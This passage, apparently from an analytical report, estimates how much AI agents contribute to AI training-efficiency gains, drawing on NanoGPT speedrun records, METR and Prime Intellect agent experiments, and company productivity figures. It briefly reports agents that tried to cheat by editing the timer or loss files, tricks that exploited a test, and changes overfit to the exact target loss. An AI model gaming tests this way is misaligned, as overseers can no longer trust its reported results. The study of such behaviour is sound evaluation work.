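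Ideas tested on small models can carry over to much larger ones. Jordan's group worked out many of Muon's details in an earlier speed contest for image classifiers, and a draft paper by Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested the iteration. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were later trained with Muon, according to METR. Both are Chinese language models thousands of times larger than the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model.

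Other speedrun ideas have at least worked at intermediate scale. Jordan and colleagues enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that many recent improvements to his nanochat project had come from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

But METR puts only one of the 77 records, Muon, in this category, and the organizers expect some tricks to fail in large models. None of the AI-credited records is known to have spread as Muon did.

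### The four AI-credited records

All four came from specialized systems that AI companies had built for research or optimization, rather than ordinary coding assistants. Aster, the system behind record #69, works much like AlphaEvolve. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) reports that the system needs far fewer attempts than earlier ones, which would make it practical for tests that take hours, but Bicker works for the company that makes it.

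| Record | AI system | Company | Change | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #32 | Hiverge | Hiverge AI | Faster communication between chips, better gates on skip connections and more 16-bit arithmetic | 1.2% |
| #60 | Locus | Intology | One fused kernel for calculating the loss | 0.9% |
| #69 | Aster | Aster AI Labs | Kernels that read memory more efficiently | 1.6% |
| #72 | Station | Dualverse AI | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter sequences early in training | No published figure |

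The gain for #32 is 1.9 seconds, the difference between the public times of 2.656 and 2.625 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates how many seconds each of 16 improvements saved in 2025, which allows a cross-check. Three of them match the description of the Hiverge record, and their estimated savings add up to about 2 seconds, close to the official difference. This is 7% of the 28 seconds on the whole list.

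The gains for #60 and #69 are less certain because their source, Wizwand's *Training Speed Optimization on NanoGPT Speedrun (record)*, lists them without a unit. They are probably percentages, since the same list gives 1.3 for Hiverge. Even if they are seconds, the calculation hardly changes, because a run took between 86 and 141 seconds at that time.

Wizwand has no entry for Station, so the table below uses two alternative assumptions about record #72, either that its gain was average for the period, at about 1.3%, or that it cut the time by 8%, the largest cut METR reports for any record since #19. Each share is the sum of the logarithms of the gains, divided by ln(31), which is 3.43, or by 0.62, the logarithm of the speedup since record #31.

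| | Sum of logarithms | Share of progress since May 2024 | Share of progress since record #31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge, Locus and Aster only | 0.037 | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| With an average gain for Station | 0.050 | 1.5% | 8.1% |
| With an 8% cut for Station | 0.120 | 3.5% | 19% |

The middle row is the most plausible. Its total gain equals about 17 days of progress at 3x a year. Muon alone contributed more than four times as many days. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) describes a human record from January 2026 as a 5.6-second improvement. That is about as much time as the four AI-credited records saved combined, and most of it came from using information about pairs of tokens.

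AI systems set four of the 46 records from #32 to #77, or 8.7%, and contributed about 8% of the speedup. Their average record therefore gave about as much speedup as everyone else's, and AI contributed little of the total because it set few records.

METR rated all four as shallow or moderate and found that none was an invention. Four records are too few to show that AI is weaker at invention than people are. If one in three recent records is an invention, four records chosen at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time. METR says the four look similar to recent human contributions.

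Station's run also found that one setting in the training code had no effect because the compiled version of the program ignored it. People had overlooked this error for months. Finding such errors is a useful contribution even when the idea behind the fix is simple.

Records #60 and #69 changed only kernels, so at least two of the four AI contributions would be missing from a count of operations.

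### A later result from Recursive

By the end of April 2026 there were 82 records, and the total speedup had reached 33x. In June, the company Recursive announced that its automated research system had beaten the record at the time. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a fall from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, while a post reproduced in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) gives 77.34 seconds. It is unclear whether the maintainers accepted the result as an official record.

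Cutting the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds is a 2.8% gain, larger than the known gain of any earlier AI-credited record. If this record counts, and if no other record since March credits an AI system, AI's share rises to about 2.2% of all progress and 11% of the progress since record #31.

Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* describes the same result as beating "a two-year human leaderboard record". This is misleading because the contest was two years old, but the record was less than three months old and built on several AI contributions. Recursive improved on two years of work by 2.8% rather than replacing it.

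### What an agent achieves for its budget

Like the companies' announcements, the list of records leaves out failed attempts. It also doesn't show how much computing the AI systems used or how closely people directed them. In July 2026, METR addressed part of this problem by running agents on the speedrun and recording what they spent.

METR summarizes each agent's result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better only on smaller budgets. The measure assumes that agents start well but run out of ideas sooner than people do. In METR's comparison to apple picking, an agent that can reach only some of the apples may pick those quickly, but paying it to continue gains little. An agent that stayed ahead of people at every budget would have no horizon.

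METR first estimated how much human labor each improvement took. It interviewed two experienced contestants about six of their records, which took about 142 hours in total and produced a combined 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. It also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. Where METR could compare them with the contestants' own estimates, Claude's were about 37% too low. After correcting for this, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at a wage of $150 an hour.

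By this estimate, the labor behind all 82 records cost only about $250,000. The cost of a 1% gain also stayed stable as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although one would expect ideas to become harder to find. The true cost of human progress is probably higher, because both figures leave out the work of outside researchers whose papers the contestants used and some of the time the contestants spent thinking and talking about ideas.

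METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from record #78 of March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to about $10,000 over five days on the model and chips combined. METR kept the timer and the loss calculation in files that the agent could not edit, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test.

METR then reran each of the agents' claimed improvements more than 40 times. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, and with that many, some will look faster by luck. None of the progress that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had claimed remained after the reruns.

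| Model | Gain after reruns | Horizon if people need $1,000 for 1% | Horizon at $2,500 for 1% | Horizon at $10,000 for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |

METR's main estimate is that people need $2,500 to gain 1%. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 therefore means that it had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300, as a person would have. It gained little more from the rest of its budget, while people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The two other models in the test also made real progress, with horizons of at least $600.

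The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If people need $10,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8 was still ahead when its budget ran out. The gains do not depend on that estimate, and they are small. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a 1.5% gain equals five days of progress and a 1% gain just over three.

Experiments used about 70–90% of the money, and many were probably wasteful because the agents had so many chips available. A better setup would achieve the same gains for less money, but METR doubts that it would make them much larger.

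METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes they would accept. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. The best change was GPT-5.5's faster method of loading text, worth about 0.4%. The agent had found the delay in loading by checking how long individual training steps took. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain from a shorter training schedule that gave more of the steps to the last stage.

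The rejected changes relied too closely on the exact target. For example, one froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. The maintainer described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. This is a serious limitation for frontier training, where developers want methods that transfer.

### Newer models and a different track

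METR did not test the strongest models of late 2026, but the AI company Prime Intellect has tried some of them on a separate track of the speedrun. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the training schedule, the initial parameters and a few other settings. They try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, explains that this makes the track more about finding the best method than making a program fast.

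Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, from May 2026, describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs over about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. It reports that the best public record at the start was 3,225 steps. Opus 4.7 eventually got down to 2,930 and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, while the best human result was 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, and they could see what other contestants had published.

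A later experiment removed that advantage. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked without internet access and started from a tuned but fairly ordinary baseline of 3,290 steps. By then, someone had claimed a record of 2,600 steps, which Prime Intellect treats as the human record.

| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap to the record that it closed | Running time of the best run |
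|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the best model METR tested, so METR's horizons probably understate what current models could do on the main track. Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, which would equal 62 days of progress at 3x a year if each step took as long as before.

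But the comparison with METR's gains of 1% to 1.5% is unfair. METR's agents started from a record that people had spent almost two years improving. Prime Intellect's agents had far more room to improve because their baseline left out most of the contest's discoveries, and they did not beat the record. According to Prime Intellect, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and almost every model found similar ideas.

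GPT-5.5's two results suggest how much agents gain from other people's work. It got down to 2,950 steps with access to public records, but only to 3,234 without the internet. The second run was short, which may explain some of the difference.

The models differed mainly in how well they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and returned to old ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Opus 5 set one of its records by retesting a setting this way. This persistence should also help in larger research projects, although each test there costs much more.

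The table shows each model's best run, so a typical run would have done worse. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, picked the best after 24 hours and let it continue if it looked promising.

### Agent results on nanochat

Agents have made larger gains on a test that Karpathy designed for them. It uses a small model from his nanochat project and a simple procedure called autoresearch. An agent edits the training script, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the loss improves. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* says this demonstrates that the procedure works, but cautions that it does not show how far automated research can scale.

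After Karpathy's agent improved the script overnight, several dozen people and hundreds of their agents continued the work in a public project called autoresearch@home. Recursive's system then beat their best result. Bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts text better, fell from 0.9372 to 0.9109. In training time, Recursive's version matched the quality of Karpathy's overnight result about 1.3 times faster. That speedup equals about 87 days of progress at 3x a year.

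For the comparison, Recursive averaged the earlier solution's results over ten runs and removed some minor tricks that exploited the test. In another experiment, its system started from a much simpler program and improved it from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public solution. The company acknowledges that the underlying models may have already learned many of the techniques in training.

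On a logarithmic scale, the nanochat gain is about nine times as large as the 2.8% that the same system achieved on the speedrun. This is probably because autoresearch was a newer problem with more savings left to find, while expert contestants had already worked on the speedrun for two years. Frontier developers have also tuned their training code for years, so the speedrun is probably the better guide to how much agents could improve that code, though both tests use tiny models.

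### Prior knowledge and human help

An agent can also appear to discover an improvement that it is recalling. METR originally started some runs from record #12, which dates from November 2024. In these runs, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then used methods from later records, so METR did not count the runs as evidence. When METR asked the models about records after #78, none could recall any, so the gains in its main test were probably genuine discoveries.

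The models may still have practiced on the speedrun during training. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether theirs did. A new record provides an automatic reward, so Bakouch recommends the contest as a training environment. Such practice would make a model look better on the speedrun than on an equally difficult problem it had never seen.

Human work is also hard to separate from AI work in the official records. Each of the four AI-credited records names a person as well, and nobody outside the companies knows how much that person contributed. The rules do not require contestants to disclose AI assistance, so some of the other records may contain ideas or code from AI systems. The 8% share could therefore be too high or too low.

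METR tested only agents working by themselves, but an experienced contestant using an agent might well do better than either alone. One contestant it interviewed said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. If that is generally true, an agent could help a lot by testing a person's ideas, even if its own are mostly small adjustments. METR suggests comparing contestants with and without AI assistance, but expects this to be hard to organize.

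## AI-written research code and reported gains in researcher productivity

METR's speedrun tests measured what agents achieve alone. Inside AI companies, agents more often write code and run experiments for a researcher. If this helps the researcher find a better optimizer two months sooner, the researcher still gets the credit. The companies mostly publish figures on AI's share of the code, the hours that agents run and the productivity gains that employees think they get. Estimating AI's effect on the efficiency trend from any of these figures requires several more assumptions.

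### AI's share of the code and the work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Elsewhere, Anthropic uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, which includes the first year of the increase.

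Together, the two figures suggest that Claude's true share is above 80%. If output rose from 1 unit to 8 and Claude wrote 80% of it, people would have written the other 1.6 units, 60% more than before. That is unlikely for engineers who hand most of their coding to Claude. Anthropic says that its method misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes code that other software generates automatically.

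*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an Alphabet figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in productivity. In an exchange on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, one writer guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Another replies that engineers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so quality would have to have fallen a lot for that guess to be right.

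In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives a starting point of 1% in March. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other work records, and according to its September post, its own models did the rating.

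The index measures how Anthropic divides its work between people and AI, so it could rise without any change in the company's pace. For example, a researcher might hand a task to Claude but spend as long supervising Claude's work as the task used to take.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday defined as eight hours. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher by agent use now uses more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Agent-workdays measure running time rather than results, so the ratio does not mean that OpenAI has in effect quadrupled its research staff.

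### What researchers say they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

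Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that one straightforward reading of the 4x claim is that Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and one in which every technical employee somehow did four hours of work in each hour. According to the post, a gain of that size would "radically shorten" its author's forecasts for AI progress.

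METR (2026) criticized how Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers at many organizations between February and April 2026, and distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed, while the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. On one of those three questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

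The value figures are more relevant to the efficiency trend, but they also have problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. METR's employees, who know the research on overestimation best, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both were overstating the change.

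People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. This is a good reason to discount the 2026 surveys, but it doesn't show by how much, because those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now and used much weaker tools.

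Work logs avoid some of this bias. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI model read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR employees and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x per person. The estimates cover only tasks on which people chose to use AI, and METR's *Notes* describes the method as a way to find an upper bound.

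### Kwa's argument from eight times the code

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer productivity from the code instead of asking people. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, defines researcher uplift as the factor by which researchers would have to speed up all their activities to gain as much as they do from AI. He estimates the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic with four premises:

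1. A line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so eight times as many lines means eight times as much code.
2. Before AI, researchers spent half their time on coding, and their output depends on both code and other work.
3. AI does not speed up the other work, such as thinking, planning and communicating.
4. Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

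research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Let β be the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

Extra code may be of little use without extra ideas, so Kwa repeats the calculation with a more general formula, in which a parameter σ measures how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. When σ is low, researchers need the two in nearly fixed proportions.

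| σ | Speedup per hour of coding needed to explain 8x | Share of time now spent on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because each scenario has to match the observed 8x increase in code output. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding vastly more productive. That would free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup explains the 8x.

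The title refers to a coincidence in the mathematics. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of the uplift is approximately

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Since 8 is close to that, σ has almost no effect.

The result is much more sensitive to the first two premises. Kwa keeps β at 0.5 and acknowledges a more thorough analysis should vary it. With the Cobb–Douglas formula and an eightfold increase in code, the uplift exceeds 2x only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time.

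The eightfold increase in lines per person should probably be adjusted downward. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83, which would reduce the 8x to about 4.4x. He doubts the true correction is much more than 2x, because lines per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8.0 times in the next two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code.

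Some of the code may also have little value. In the forum version of *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa quotes his colleague Nate Rush's objection that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, Anthropic's engineers are producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. The table below gives the Cobb–Douglas uplift under each assumption.

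| Real increase in code | Uplift if coding took 30% of the time | If it took 50% | If it took 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x, with no discount | 1.9x | 2.8x | 4.3x |
| 4.4x, after Kwa's correction for wordiness | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| 2.5x, Rush's figure | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.9x |

With Rush's figure of 2.5, the uplift stays below 2x in every column. It also becomes more sensitive to σ, because 2.5 is far from e². For β = 0.5, the general formula gives 1.72x at σ = 0.5 and 1.45x at σ = 2.

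The premise that researchers divide their time sensibly is also open to doubt. Kwa concludes from it that code must be a fairly good substitute for other work. One forum commenter pointed out that someone who is sure code is a poor substitute could instead conclude that researchers are spending too much time on it. Kwa agrees that they might be, because coding with AI is fun.

It is also unclear how much of the code is for research. The same commenter suspects that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but nobody would otherwise have done the work, and it doesn't make training cheaper.

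Premise 3, however, is deliberately pessimistic. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa also calculates that if AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the estimate is 2.33x to 2.66x, or 1.84x to 2.08x with the correction for wordiness. His central estimate is about 2.5x.

An uplift above 2x is therefore plausible, but the 8x figure does not establish it. The actual uplift depends mostly on how useful the extra lines are and how much of the job used to be coding, and Anthropic has published neither.

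A 2.83x uplift for researchers would speed up research as a whole by less than 2.83x, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that raises the labor speedup to the power 0.55, which turns 2.83x into 1.77x. Rush's figure would give about 1.3x. Both results are compatible with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

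### From a line of code to an efficiency gain

Some direct evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that code grows faster than finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. On a logarithmic scale, releases grew about a quarter as much as activity. At that ratio, eight times as much code would yield about 1.7 times as much finished work. This comparison is rough, since 180% is the top of a range and a software release is not a research result.

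An efficiency gain takes at least five steps. Someone has the idea, implements it, tests it, gets the code through review and builds the method into a major training run. Suppose implementation takes four weeks, testing takes three and the other steps take one each. If AI makes implementation eight times as fast, the total falls from 10 weeks to 6.5, so the work goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave six weeks. A team can do better by writing code for one idea while it tests another, but then it may run short of chips or reviewers.

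People still provide most of the direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically decide what to do and Claude decides how to do it. At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning.

AI's judgment is improving, but the best evidence for this comes from moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Anthropic took 129 such moments and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

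It isn't clear that more ideas would help. A software developer commenting on the forum version of Kwa's post said that agents let the team test more product ideas, but good ones turn up about as often as before. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. In both cases, the difficulty is finding good ideas rather than having enough ideas.

Implementation has changed the most. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude model judged whether it had succeeded. OpenAI's agents still need help with longer tasks. Over the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

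Some of this help prevents wasted compute rather than discovering anything. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. The chip time this saved, like the repairs that keep utilization constant, would not appear in a count of operations.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose along with the use of coding agents and reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI's supply of compute, which also limits how many experiments can be run, grew a lot over the same period, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

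An episode in the same month suggests that compute is scarce. OpenAI restricted its then-unreleased Astra model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers apparently had other experiments ready to run. If experiments are already waiting for chips, faster coding may just lengthen the queue, unless agents also help people choose better experiments or reduce the compute each one needs. The agents also use compute that could otherwise go to experiments.

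Claude writes code at Anthropic faster than people can check it, so review has become a bottleneck. Automatic tests are a poor substitute for human review. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes by recent agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change. In a retrospective check, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service, so it is useful but probably can't replace human reviewers.

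A method that passes all of these steps can still fail when developers apply it to a larger model. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between starting performance and the best achievable performance. The agents closed 97% of it with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A training method that failed in the same way would not improve frontier efficiency, even if agents had found it quickly.

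### Disclosures that would allow attribution

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Many concern oversight, but several would supply numbers missing from the arguments above.

| Proposed disclosure | What it would help to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed performance, by company | Whether efficiency is improving faster than before | The company may need to train or test additional models |
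| Performance of people with AI, people without AI, and AI alone | How much AI adds on the same task | Recruiting skilled people is expensive |
| How researchers divide their time | How much of the job is coding, and whether review is taking its place | Time-tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Defects in AI-generated code and analyses | How much of the extra output is usable | The company has to track each output after its release |
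| How the company divides its compute | Whether agents are taking chips from experiments | Someone has to classify each use |
| Number of researchers, and compute's share of research spending | How much of an acceleration could come from more staff or chips | Companies may consider the figures sensitive |

Time records would improve Kwa's estimate. If they reach back far enough, they could replace his guess that coding took half of researchers' time. Any shift toward or away from coding would also indicate σ. An easy test for wordiness came out of the forum discussion. AI could delete as many useless lines as possible from samples of human-written and AI-written code without changing what the code does, and the company could compare how much of each remains.

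For surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of individual employees. It also suggests an experiment in which some people lose access to AI for a month. This would be hard to do, since METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI.

These metrics would still not identify which efficiency gains came from AI. To identify them, a developer would need to record every improvement it adopted, with the measured saving, the source of the idea, the author of the code and the time each step took. The speedrun's public list contains much of this information, which is why METR could estimate where the speedrun's progress came from. A frontier developer's version would reveal valuable secrets, so it would probably have to stay confidential. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments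 for the more sensitive metrics, possibly with only industry-wide totals.

Outside evaluators are another option. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several organizations access to its systems and data comparable to its employees' access. METR published an independent assessment of the company in November 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal.

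## How large AI contributions must be before the trend shows them

Anyone who doesn't want to rely on METR's judgment about Anthropic has to look for AI's effect in published models, where only a large effect would be visible. If analysts have ten suitable models a year, and each model's measured efficiency is typically off by a factor of two, efficiency growth would have to rise from 3x to about 6.4x a year, and stay there for two years, to stand out clearly from the noise. Smaller contributions could be real and valuable without anyone outside the company noticing them.

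### Adding up small savings

If efficiency improves 3x a year, a 1% saving, the size of AlphaEvolve's cut in Gemini's training time, is worth about 3.3 days of progress. To match the whole trend, a developer's AI systems would have to find about 109 independent savings of that size a year, or about two a week. To match a tenth of it, they would need about 11 a year, or one every 33 days.

| Efficiency trend | 1% savings a year that equal the whole trend | 1% savings a year that equal a tenth of it |
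|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 40 | 4 |
| 3x a year | 109 | 11 |
| 10x a year | 229 | 23 |

The effect on the trend depends on whether these savings add to human discoveries or replace them. If they all add to human discoveries, 11 savings a year would raise the trend from 3x to 3.35x, and 109 would raise it to about 9x. If they all replace human discoveries, the trend would stay at 3x.

Labor costs would not rule out that many gains on a small model. METR (2026) estimated that a further 1% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor, so 109 such gains would cost about $270,000. But the agents METR tested stopped making much progress after gains of 1% to 1.5%.

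Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, set out the apple-picking comparison that METR later used. The comparison implies that once one agent has taken the improvements within its reach, a second agent finds much less. In the forum version, *An Apple-Picking Model for AI R&D*, they estimate from a "very loose reading of the evidence" that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about as much as a month of professional effort. To go further, the agents need a stronger model or better supporting software.

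Each generation of models therefore brings a one-time jump, and only repeated jumps can add to the yearly trend. If a developer gets four new generations a year and each cuts the cost of training by 1.5%, the cuts add up to 20 days of progress, or about 5.5% of the trend. To contribute a tenth of the trend, each generation would have to cut the cost by about 2.7%. Frontier training code has many more parts than the speedrun, so agents may find more to improve, but expert engineers have already worked on most of those parts.

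### Ceilings and growth spurts

Kernel improvements could not produce 109 savings a year for long. That many would triple training speed every year, but a run at 50% utilization can at most double its speed, which equals just under eight months of the trend. A more realistic rise from 50% to 60% utilization equals 61 days of the trend.

Other parts of training have much more room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that some algorithms have become more efficient by orders of magnitude and may continue to improve. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in optimizing inference, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. This unevenness leads to the growth spurts they describe, in which AI improves one component until another limits overall progress.

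Their example is a training method with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost, each fraction is a cost.

Cunningham's team holds the first process fixed, but a numerical example is more realistic if people keep improving that process. Suppose each process initially accounts for half the cost and both become 3x as efficient every year. AI then raises the second process's rate to 10x a year, while the first stays at 3x.

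| Year | Cost of the first process | Cost of the second process | Total cost | Growth in overall efficiency that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 16.7 | 5 | 21.7 | 4.6x |
| 2 | 5.56 | 0.5 | 6.06 | 3.6x |
| 3 | 1.85 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 3.2x |
| 4 | 0.617 | 0.005 | 0.622 | 3.1x |

Overall growth jumps to 4.6x in the first year, then falls back toward 3x. AI still improves its part tenfold every year, but that part makes up a shrinking share of the remaining cost, less than 1% by the fourth year. Efficiency stays almost twice as high as the old trend would have made it, because AI has removed almost all of a cost that was half the total. Someone who looked only at the first year might predict a permanent acceleration.

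A spurt can last longer if AI starts to improve the other process too. Data may be the most important case, since better data probably accounts for much of the trend. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that AI may be able to keep producing better data for later stages of training. For example, it could help design the tasks that models practice on in reinforcement learning.

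A shortage of training compute could also stop a spurt. As an extreme case, the paper gives the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. The paper gives this formula in response to Gundlach's evidence that some innovations save more in larger runs. However, developers may have found such innovations because their compute was growing. With a fixed amount, they and their AI systems might look for methods that help in smaller runs.

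### Discoveries that people would have made

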